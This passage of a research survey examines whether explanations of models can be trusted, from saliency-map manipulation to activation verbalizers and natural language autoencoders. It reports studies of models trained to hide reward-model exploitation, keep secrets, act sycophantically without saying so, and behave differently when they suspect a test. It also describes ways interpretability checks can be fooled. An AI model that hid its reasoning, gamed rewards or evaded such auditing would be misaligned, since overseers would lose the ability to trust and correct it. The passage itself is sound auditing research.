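An explanation can change while the prediction stays the same when one model receives two similar inputs, or when two models receive the same input. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found an assumption about each case in research on language models. The first is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The second is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg left discussion of whether these assumptions are valid to later work.

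Even if every premise is true, the argument does not show which explanation is unfaithful. People tend to trust the original explanation because it looks sensible, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a convincing explanation may be inaccurate. Anyone who could judge its accuracy by looking at it would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

### One model, two similar inputs

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the success of their attacks to the network's fragility rather than to a fault in the saliency methods. They argue that each map correctly shows how sensitive the score is at its own input, and that the maps differ because the network's slopes change abruptly, like those of $\max(x_1, x_2)$. If so, the network reached the two predictions in somewhat different ways.

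*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends this objection to all attribution methods. A label is weak evidence about the computation that produced it, because even a model that chose between two labels at random would give two inputs the same label half the time.

Ju and colleagues tested this on a model whose reasoning is partly visible. One network selects about 20% of the words in a sentence from a film review, and a second network sees only those words and decides whether the sentence is positive. If the selection changes, the second network must be using different information. They replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, searching for replacements that changed the selection as much as possible without changing the label. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version whose selection shared no words with the original selection, even when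 they counted synonyms as the same word. When they replaced 20% of the words, the figure was 50.5%. For these sentences, an attribution method that gave both versions the same explanation would have been wrong.

This model may be more fragile than most. It passes on only a few words from each short sentence, so a small change in how it ranks the words can replace the whole selection. The experiment shows that a model can reach the same label in different ways, but not that this happened in the attacks on image classifiers. Dombrowski and colleagues kept every class probability nearly constant, but 1,000 probabilities cannot determine how the output changes with each of 150,528 pixel values.

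Even if the objection is right that the gradient map is a correct measurement, the map can still be of little use. A doctor deciding where to take a biopsy needs a map that would look much the same if the noise in the scan were slightly different.

### Two models, one input

Retraining a model to change its explanations might also change how it makes decisions. Heo and colleagues checked this by altering pixels in order of importance and measuring how quickly the prediction deteriorated. The usual measure is the average drop in the probability of the predicted class $\hat y$:

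$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[p(\hat y \mid x_i) - p(\hat y \mid x_i^{(k)})\Big]$$

Here $x_i^{(k)}$ is image $i$ after the tester alters the top $k$ percent of its pixels. If a map ranks the pixels well, the probability drops quickly as $k$ increases.

Heo and colleagues compared DenseNet121 before and after retraining it to suppress the top pixels in its Grad-CAM maps. For each network, they altered the pixels of 10,000 images in three orders: by the original map, by the new map and at random. The original map's order affected the two networks' predictions almost identically, so the retrained network still seemed to depend on the same pixels. In both networks, the new map's order harmed predictions less than a random order did. They concluded that the new map was wrong.

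The comparison with random order is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the retraining lowered the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, so the new order leaves many of them until late. The matching curves are better evidence that the network's reasoning stayed the same, although they are averages and could hide differences in individual images. They also cover only one network, one explanation method and one kind of retraining.

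Ju and colleagues also point out that altering a feature and recording the effect is itself an attribution method, so a test that does this measures how well two attribution methods agree. By changing how they altered the sentences, they could make any of three methods come out best. Deleting words favoured a method that deletes words, and replacing them with likely alternatives favoured a method that does the same. This is a serious problem for ranking explanation methods, but less so for Heo and colleagues' main comparison, which found that two networks respond alike to the same altered images. That finding holds whether or not the test measures importance correctly.

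Researchers have had a similar dispute about attention weights. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reported that quite different weights often gave essentially the same output, and treated the alternatives as equally plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that nobody had shown a trained model would compute those weights. The earlier experiments had changed the weights separately for each text, without changing the part of the model that produces them.

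Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to make nearly the same predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but the weights differed less than in the earlier experiments. They then gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the altered weights were as good a guide to which words matter as the originals, the simpler model should perform as well with either set. The table shows its F1 scores on two sets of hospital records and two sets of film reviews.

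| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The altered weights were worse than equal weights on the film reviews. On the anaemia records, they were as good as the original weights, so two different sets of weights can both pick out useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and a second explanation does not refute the first.

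They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting weights. For patients without diabetes, attention varied considerably between these models, even though none was trained to mislead. A researcher who wants to show that an altered explanation is unusual first needs to know how much explanations vary between ordinary training runs.

### Which inputs count

What a model relies on also depends on which inputs are considered. The projected explanation of Anders and colleagues shows that gender matters most in the bank's altered credit model among real applicants, whose tax never varies separately from their income. The ordinary gradient shows that the score responds far more strongly to income and tax when all possible inputs are included.

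Two models that give the same score to every possible input have identical gradients. If two models' gradient maps differ, their scores must differ on some inputs, though perhaps only on ones nobody will ever submit.

However, two models can make identical predictions from different scores. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding any function $g(x)$ to all the scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged:

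$$\frac{e^{S_l(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_l(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

Adding the same function $g$ to every class score changes the gradient of the score for class $l$ from $\nabla S_l$ to $\nabla S_l + \nabla g$. Suppose a model has two classes with scores $2x_1$ and 0. Adding $10x_2$ to both changes the gradient of the first score from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 10)$. The second input now gets 83% of the credit, although it never affects the probabilities.

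*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that a Grad-CAM heatmap can change while the prediction stays the same. The altered network's pre-softmax scores depend strongly on one corner of its last grid, which radically changes heatmaps based on those scores but not heatmaps based on the probabilities. The altered heatmap is correct about the score but misleading about the prediction. A user can avoid the problem by explaining the probability instead.

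### The same computation with a different map

An even simpler change can alter a map while leaving almost the entire computation intact. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to compensate. If $m$ is the shift, $w$ a neuron's weights and $b$ its constant, the new constant is $b - w^\top m$, and

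$$w^\top(x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

Every neuron therefore produces the same output as before, and the plain gradient map also stays the same. But the maps change for LRP, gradient times input, and integrated gradients with a reference of zero.

For example, if a single pixel $x$ is 0.5 and the class score is $2x$, the score and the gradient times the input are both 1. After the shift, the pixel is −0.5 and the score, now computed as $2x + 2$, is still 1. But the gradient times the input is now −1, so a pixel that counted in favour of the class appears to count against it.

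The integrated gradients map changes because of the reference image. An all-zero reference is black before the shift and white after it, so the method compares the digit with a different image each time. When Kindermans and colleagues used a black reference in both cases, the maps agreed.

A black reference does not help against every shift. To plant a chosen map $\hat s$, Kindermans and colleagues added the same pattern to every image:

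$$m = \frac{\hat s}{\nabla f(x)} - x$$

where the division is pixel by pixel. For the image $x$ used to calculate $m$, the gradient times the shifted input is then exactly $\hat s$. They chose a drawing of a cat and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel, so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps for a digit, even with a black reference. Only PatternAttribution, which sets its reference from how the data vary, was unaffected among the attribution methods they tested. The network cancels the cat in its first layer, so a map that gives credit to the cat is wrong about what affects the prediction.

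### A different model with the same map

An explanation can also stay the same when it should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) progressively replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, from the output down to the first layer. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that barely changes cannot explain what the network learned.

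Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave almost the same maps throughout. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting maps by Grad-CAM's.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. When signs were counted, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and its reference, so the image stays visible whatever the gradients are.

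In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess the labels of new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. A sensible-looking map may therefore show little more than the outlines in the picture.

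*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and found that randomising the weights changed the explanations from all the methods that leave gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT. It also noted that results can depend on how the tester randomises the weights.

A method can pass these tests and still be manipulated. Heo and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM passed the tests, but they still fooled it by retraining the network. To pass, a map has to depend on the network's weights, and that dependence lets a developer change the map by changing the weights.

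### Similar accuracy without an attacker

An ordinary modelling choice can also produce different explanations. In *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026) represented each person's brain scan as a matrix of correlations between brain regions. They trained the same type of classifier with each of two standard ways of measuring the distance between matrices. To measure a region's importance, they suppressed it and recorded how much the classifier's score changed.

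On MRI scans of 96 people with Alzheimer's disease and 119 without it, the two classifiers were almost equally accurate, with ROC-AUCs of 0.825 and 0.826 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Their rankings of brain regions by overall importance had a correlation of 0.779, but the correlation was only 0.466 for the regions whose importance differed most between patients and healthy people. A researcher looking for signs of the disease could therefore reach different conclusions depending on a technical choice that hardly affects accuracy.

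Classifiers with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. The two classifiers gave the same label to 95.3% of people in the MRI data, but to only 86.7% of people in a larger set of brain-activity scans of people with and without autism. Because they are different models, each ranking may correctly describe its own classifier. But the results show that neither ranking can be treated as the only possible account of which regions carry information about the disease.

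### Three verdicts on a changed explanation

The first possibility is that the model changed, or that it processed the two inputs differently, so the new explanation may be correct. An investigator needs evidence from outside the explanation to show this, such as the words selected in Ju and colleagues' experiment or individual cases that two models label differently.

If the explanation changes but the relevant computation does not, at least one of the two explanations is wrong. The cat in the digit maps is a clear example. How much such an error matters depends on how common it is. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies the model, so it will always mislead on some inputs, and someone who searches for a counterexample will usually find one. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, instead of declaring it faithful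 or unfaithful in general.

Both explanations may also be correct, because "Which features matter?" has no single answer until the user chooses which inputs to consider, what to compare them with, and whether to explain a score or a probability. A regulator checking how the bank treats real applicants needs the projected explanation, while an engineer checking what happens when someone enters the wrong tax figure needs the unprojected one.

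## What do activation verbalizers get wrong when no one is attacking them?

Errors are harder to notice in a verbalizer's output than in a heatmap. A heatmap only marks where something mattered, while a verbalizer describes what mattered, for example that a text mentions a Korean king or that a model suspects it is being tested. A heatmap that highlights a cloud instead of a truck looks wrong at a glance, but a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one, and a precise name or number makes it more convincing.

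Sentences also have the advantage that an auditor can split a description into separate claims and check those about the input against the input itself. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, because there is no text to compare them with. Even a true claim is not a causal explanation, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents its descriptions only as readouts of an activation.

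Researchers need to know how often descriptions are wrong in ordinary use before they can tell whether a manipulation has made them worse.

### Comparing a verbalizer with a reader of the text

A verbalizer helps an auditor only if it reveals something that the auditor could not learn more simply. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if a model's internal states reveal it but its input and its answers to prompts do not. They tested two kinds of verbalizer. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an unmodified copy of the model, together with a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the copy to answer questions about activations. Activation oracles are a later form of LIT with more varied training data.

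Researchers usually test verbalizers on simple facts. For example, the explained model processes a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which the same language model got the text and the question but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, LIT and the baseline both averaged 64% over six kinds of fact, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

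A verbalizer could pass this test by recovering the words "United States" from the activations and supplying the dollar from its own knowledge. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) uses the term text inversion for cases where a verbalizer reconstructs the text around an activation and answers from that. The answer may well be true, but the auditor already has the text and could have given it to any language model. A high score on such a test makes a verbalizer look better than it is. Activation oracles are especially prone to text inversion because, in about 600,000 of their million training examples, the task is to produce the words before or after an activation.

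Li and colleagues showed that activations contain enough information for verbalizers to work this way, but not that verbalizers actually do. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations, then had an ordinary language model answer the questions from the rebuilt text. With activations from every token, this method also averaged 64%. With a single activation, the rebuilt texts were less accurate, and the method matched Patchscopes on only about half of the categories.

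Text inversion is more limited in NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the text, but a 500-token description cannot reproduce the longer training texts in full.

### Facts that only the explained model knows

To rule out text inversion, Li and colleagues asked about facts that were in neither the text nor the verbalizer's training data. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a country of origin and a favourite food, and trained the model being explained on made-up biographies and interviews. They then gave the verbalizer activations from prompts about these people.

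They made three versions of the data. In the first, the attributes fit what a person's name suggests. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third they made up the attributes as well. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Attributes fit the names | Attributes shuffled | Attributes made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 15% | 1% | 0% |
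| Patchscopes | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| LIT | 33% | 4% | 0% |

LIT did well only where a guess from the name would often be right. On the shuffled data, the verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than they matched the attributes the explained model had learned. Patchscopes' 12% comes mostly from sports and board games. It gets one attempt per layer, and there are few common sports to choose from.

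Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training the verbalizer on the made-up biographies and giving it activations from a model that had not been trained on them. LIT still named the made-up attributes 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% when the explained model had learned them. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But if the verbalizer scores as well when the explained model hasn't learned the attributes, its answers are poor evidence of what that model has learned.

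The activations may not have contained these facts in a readable form. A simple classifier trained directly on the activations averaged only 25% on the same attributes. A model can store someone's favourite food without retrieving it every time it processes the name.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with their more broadly trained oracles, using their own version of the shuffled data. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained copy to about 14% for an oracle with the full training. Accuracy was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Neither the text nor the oracle's own knowledge contained the answers, so these oracles get some privileged information from the activations. They miss most of it, since the models being explained could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about the same people.

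### Activation oracles on practical tasks

Jakkli and colleagues ran safety-relevant tests on the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3 models. They designed three of the tests so that recovering nearby words would not help.

One test used 25 pairs of problems. Each pair had a complete version, which might give the length and width of a swimming pool, and a version that left out information the model needed. The researchers took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning on the complete problems and inserted them into its reasoning on the incomplete ones. The oracle received only the activations for each phrase, so the words were the same but the context differed. It gave the same verdict in both contexts for 53 of the 54 phrases. When nothing was missing, it reported missing information 59% of the time, and it never identified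 what was missing from the incomplete problems. At those words, the explained model may not have represented that anything was missing, but that would not explain the false alarms.

In another test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem without writing out steps, and the oracle had to predict the answer. The oracle mostly said "10" or "12", even when the correct answer was 138 or −8369. The model may not have computed an answer to the harder problems yet, but the oracle also failed on 1 + 1. Jakkli and colleagues did not check whether the correct answer ranked high among the oracle's other possible answers.

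For the third test, on sycophancy, they chose questions on which Qwen3-32B switched its answer to agree with the user but never mentioned the user's preference in its written reasoning. The oracle separated these responses from ordinary ones with an AUC of at most 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A classifier trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but they tested it on its own training data, which probably inflates the figure. The test set also had only ten prompts of each kind.

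*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes the poor result on sycophancy largely to a habit of answering "No". On the paper's own sycophancy task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, for an AUC of 0.83. The habit of answering "No" cannot explain the 0.60, which is already an AUC and so does not depend on the cut-off between "Yes" and "No". A difference in the models or the test data is a more likely reason.

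Many of the oracle's answers to open questions were too general to be wrong. Jakkli and colleagues had a language model grade responses from 33 pieces of reasoning, and it rated 49.4% of the responses vague or generic. A typical response described the model as uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation, which fits almost any arithmetic problem. More specific answers were often false. The oracle referred to the letters of the word "BANANA" for a problem about arranging plates in a circle, and to eggs laid by hens for one about melting ice cubes.

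The wording of a question can also change an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings changed the oracles' scores by about 10%. When asked to explain one of the model's answers, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about making a brand name memorable. The researchers found such errors harder to recognise than an NLA's, because an oracle can build a plausible explanation around the question.

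### Why a model changes course

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" and go back over a step. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle why the model did this at 2,300 such points, chosen so that the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. The figure fell to about 5% when they excluded answers that a language model could also work out from the preceding text.

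The oracle got information from the activations that the tokens they came from did not provide on their own. A language model that saw only those tokens got none of 181 cases right, and 51 right when it also saw the user's prompt. But much of what the oracle recovered may have been nearby text. In 15 further cases, the researchers changed an earlier step so that the model would go back for a different reason. The oracle changed its answer correctly in eight, each time by repeating a keyword from just before the tokens it had received.

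These tests gave the oracle very few activations. On a similar task with Qwen3-8B, Bauer and colleagues scored the original oracle's answers at 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. Although 2.10 is still a low score, it was higher than Qwen3-8B's score when reading the full text, which is evidence that the oracle does more than text inversion.

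The oracle can also already know the explained model's secrets. Qwen models lie about or refuse to discuss topics that the Chinese government censors, and the oracle started as a copy of Qwen. Across three such topics, it detected censorship in five of nine attempts with activations and in seven of nine without them. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that training on varied questions had loosened the oracle's own censorship. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of their study, recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

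### What oracles have recovered

The best evidence for oracles comes from secrets that were in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training, such as the hidden words in the Taboo game. Karvonen and colleagues also tested models that had learned to treat every user as a man, or every user as a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. On both tasks, the oracles beat the best earlier method that looks inside the model. They needed only one direct question, while the earlier methods used pipelines that researchers had tuned for each task. The oracles matched or beat the best prompting-only methods on two of the three secret-keeping tasks, but did worse on the third.

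Oracles can also describe what retraining has changed. Karvonen and colleagues retrained models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement for dangerous sports. They ran the original and retrained models on the same harmless prompt and gave the oracle the difference between their activations. An auditing agent that used the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5 on average, which is the score for correctly naming the subject of the retraining. An earlier method did equally well, but tuning it took about 100 trial runs.

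Text inversion cannot produce these results, because the prompts do not contain the secrets. The results may still overstate how well oracles would do on an ordinary model, because retraining on a narrow task can leave a strong, constant trace in the activations, and oracles are good at detecting such traces. When Jakkli and colleagues pushed a model's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate, the model's text hardly changed and another language model detected nothing unusual, but the oracle's answers already referred to adventure and the sea. Karvonen and colleagues tried to weaken the trace by mixing ordinary conversations into the retraining data, where they made up as much as 90% of the data for the Taboo and gender models.

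Better training reduces some of the errors. Bauer and colleagues replaced part of the training data with questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning, chosen so that the text so far would not reveal the answer. They also used activations from five layers instead of one and strengthened the injected activations. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and the score for being specific rose from 0.08 to 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance, but they still describe hallucinations as frequent.

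An auditor can also filter answers by whether they agree. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues asked for ten answers to each question and kept the result only if at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the questions with an answer. The filter also doesn't catch errors that the oracle makes every time, so an oracle that keeps answering "10" to arithmetic problems could easily pass.

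### How many of an NLA's claims are true

NLA descriptions also contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and check each one against the text. Broad claims about the theme were true more often than claims about named things or details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a later Alignment Forum post, gives the following rates.

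| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Haiku 4.5 sometimes misjudged claims, so the rates are approximate. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, one description named the Joseon dynasty's official annals as a source, but the text was about Korean historical records in general and did not mention the annals. An auditor can therefore learn more from a description's subject than from its names and quotations. But the 64% for themes is less impressive than it looks, because a broad claim fits many texts and is more likely to be true by chance.

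NLAs for smaller models did much worse. For Qwen2.5-7B, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that only 21% of claims were plausible after the warm start and 7.6% after reinforcement learning. By contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during reinforcement learning. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* tested Qwen 3.6-27B and found no support in the text for about 90% of names, numbers and quotations. Adding a reward for names and numbers that occur in the text raised the share that matched from 12% to 42% over 800 training steps. The reconstruction score hardly changed, which raises the separate question of whether a good reconstruction is evidence that the claims are true.

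Repetition helps an auditor decide which claims to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and found that true claims were more likely than false ones to appear at several positions. However, neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text, so the ten descriptions are not independent and a systematic mistake can also recur.

All of these rates are for claims about the input. Nobody has a comparable rate for claims about what the model was thinking, which matter most to auditors, so the evidence there comes from individual cases. In one, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used it but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that answer. A separate method that traces how internal features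 affect the output supported this explanation.

Descriptions also leave things out. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA flagged fewer of these transcripts than simply reading the model's responses did. One reason is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions for tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it, so a concept's absence from a description is weak evidence that the model isn't representing it.

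### Finding a hidden motive

The most demanding test of NLAs used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward model, the network that scores answers during training. The training data included a fictional research paper describing 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit most of them and to hide its reasons. An AI agent then investigated the model, and succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned about these flaws as a documented phenomenon.

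According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA described this as a known bias of reward models.

The NLA had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained knowledge of the fictional paper. The descriptions could have come partly from that knowledge, as in the experiments with invented people. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activations mattered too. An auditor who only wants to discover the secret may not care whether it came from the NLA's weights or the activations, but the source matters if the auditor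 wants to say what the model was representing when it wrote the recipe.

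## Does rebuilding an activation from its description show that the description is true?

Nobody can look up the meaning of an activation, so there is no answer key for marking an NLA's descriptions. NLAs have a built-in check instead. Anthropic counts an explanation as good if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation accurately from it. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The reconstructor receives the description but not the activation.
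2. It still rebuilds the activation much better than it could by guessing.
3. The description must therefore be a true description of the activation.

The first two statements show only that the description carries information about the activation, and a false sentence can do that too. Suppose there are two activations, $(1, 0)$ for texts about dogs and $(0, 1)$ for texts about baking. A verbalizer that writes "dogs" for the first and "baking" for the second allows perfect reconstruction. So does one that swaps the two words, if the reconstructor has learned the swap. Both NLAs have an FVE of 1, even though every description the second one writes is false.

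The same holds for any rule $\sigma$ that exchanges descriptions one for one. If the verbalizer writes $\sigma(z)$ in place of $z$ and the new reconstructor $\text{AR}'$ reverses the exchange, then

$$\text{AR}'(\sigma(z)) = \text{AR}(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))) = \text{AR}(z)$$

and the reconstruction error is exactly what it was before.

A defender of the check can reply that real NLAs do not start with arbitrary labels. Both halves are copies of a language model already trained on English, so a true description should be the easiest one for the reconstructor to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this. Deleting a single true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. The FVE also dropped only slightly when they paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, so the reconstructor seems to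 rely on meaning more than exact wording.

Translating a false statement about baking into French does not make it true. Deleting claims also had noisy effects for individual texts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims. Deleting false claims affected the reconstruction more when they were related to the text than when they were unrelated. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score measures how close a claim's wording comes to the activation, and that true claims score better only because they are usually the closest.

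### An NLA that started with false descriptions

An NLA's warm start trains it to imitate another model's guesses about a language model's internal processing. If true descriptions allow better reconstruction, later training should correct an NLA that started with bad guesses. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, changing only Claude's warm-start guesses.

They began by adding a stock sentence to every guess: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence. Within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total, the sentence had disappeared completely. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

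The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, for example by comparing the structure of a list to the city's merchant networks. The references to Carthage disappeared almost as quickly, appearing in 9% of descriptions after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 descriptions in 1,000 still mentioned Carthage, but without affection, as in a reference to Carthage College.

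Training can thus remove text that carries no information. To test whether it also removes false text that carries information, the researchers asked Claude to write statements that were related to each text but entirely false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. However, what Claude wrote was not entirely false, because it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly.

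They graded the results by how many claims were "plausible", which they defined as objectively true. If a passage is about greyhounds, the claim that it is about dogs is plausible. They avoided the word "true" because it could suggest that a claim matches the model's computation, which nobody can check. Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with instructions to be lenient.

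| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible after warm start | Plausible after all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses (control) | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

After the warm start, the reconstructor reached an FVE of only 0.33 on Claude's false statements, compared with 0.61 on the ordinary guesses. Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of that gap, yet 99.3% of the claims were still implausible at the end.

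One of the researchers' two explanations is that a few true details are enough. Descriptions in the open-model NLAs usually have three paragraphs, and the last one discusses the final token of the text. *Some observations about NLA explanations* suggests that this paragraph matters most for reconstruction. In earlier tests, deleting it ruined the reconstruction, while deleting both of the others had almost no effect. When the researchers trained an NLA with only the last paragraph of each guess, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

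Their other explanation is that Claude may invent different falsehoods for different kinds of text, and the reconstructor can learn the pattern. They compare this with subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up another model's preference for an animal by training on numbers that the other model generated. If this explanation is right, the false sentences work like the swapped labels for dogs and baking.

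In a quick follow-up, an NLA was trained to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing it. After the warm start, its FVE was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a new control. After reinforcement learning, both scored 0.67. The NLA trained to quote wrote loose imitations of the text, often with the right subject or tone and the right last word, but with wrong details. Very different kinds of description can therefore reach the same score.

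These experiments used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's setup. Even the control NLA was wrong most of the time, though less often than the one it was compared with. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes far more true claims, and false descriptions might not do as well compared with its descriptions. Its FVE is only 0.61, though, so a higher FVE does not reliably go with more accurate descriptions.

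Anders and colleagues proved a similar result about classifiers: two networks can agree on all real data and still have almost any two explanations. In both cases, the measured score does little to determine the explanation. But two classifiers with different gradient maps are different functions, so each map can be correct about its own network. The two NLAs describe the same activations of the same model, so where they contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and their scores do not show which.

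### Reversing one claim at a time

A high score for a whole description might still be evidence for its individual claims if the score fell whenever one of them was wrong. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test changes one claim to a false alternative, for example by replacing one king's name with another's, and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets:

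$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

Here $z$ is the description, $z_{\neg c}$ is the same description with claim $c$ reversed, and $\tilde r$ is the similarity between the rebuilt and original activations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if reversing it lowers $\tilde r$ by more than a set threshold. A false claim can be grounded, because the definition depends only on how the claim affects the reconstruction.

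The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 4.2% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded with a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% with 0.05 and 1.6% with 0.10. For almost all of these claims, then, the score would have been about the same if the verbalizer had written something else.

The test's results depend heavily on how much text the edits change. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded. The reported figures come from a model whose edits changed only the intended claim 99.3% of the time. These figures are a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be present in the activation only 28% of the time.

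Paraphrasing the whole description lowered the reconstruction score from 0.84 to 0.75. Removing words such as "the" and "of" instead lowered it to 0.72, and removing the content words lowered it to 0.04. Dingeto concludes that the reconstructor uses the gist of the description and not its specific facts. The activations themselves may contain few specific facts, since a probe (a simple classifier trained directly on them) recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject.

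*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* seems to contradict this. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and style but keeping the names lowered it by only 0.072. Most of the original specifics were false, yet the reconstructor depended on them. Both findings can be right if names convey the gist. The name of the wrong Korean king still points to Korean history, and so do the other names in the description, so changing one of them hurts reconstruction only a little, while changing all of them hurts it a lot. The experiments also used different models and different measures.

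### Private codes

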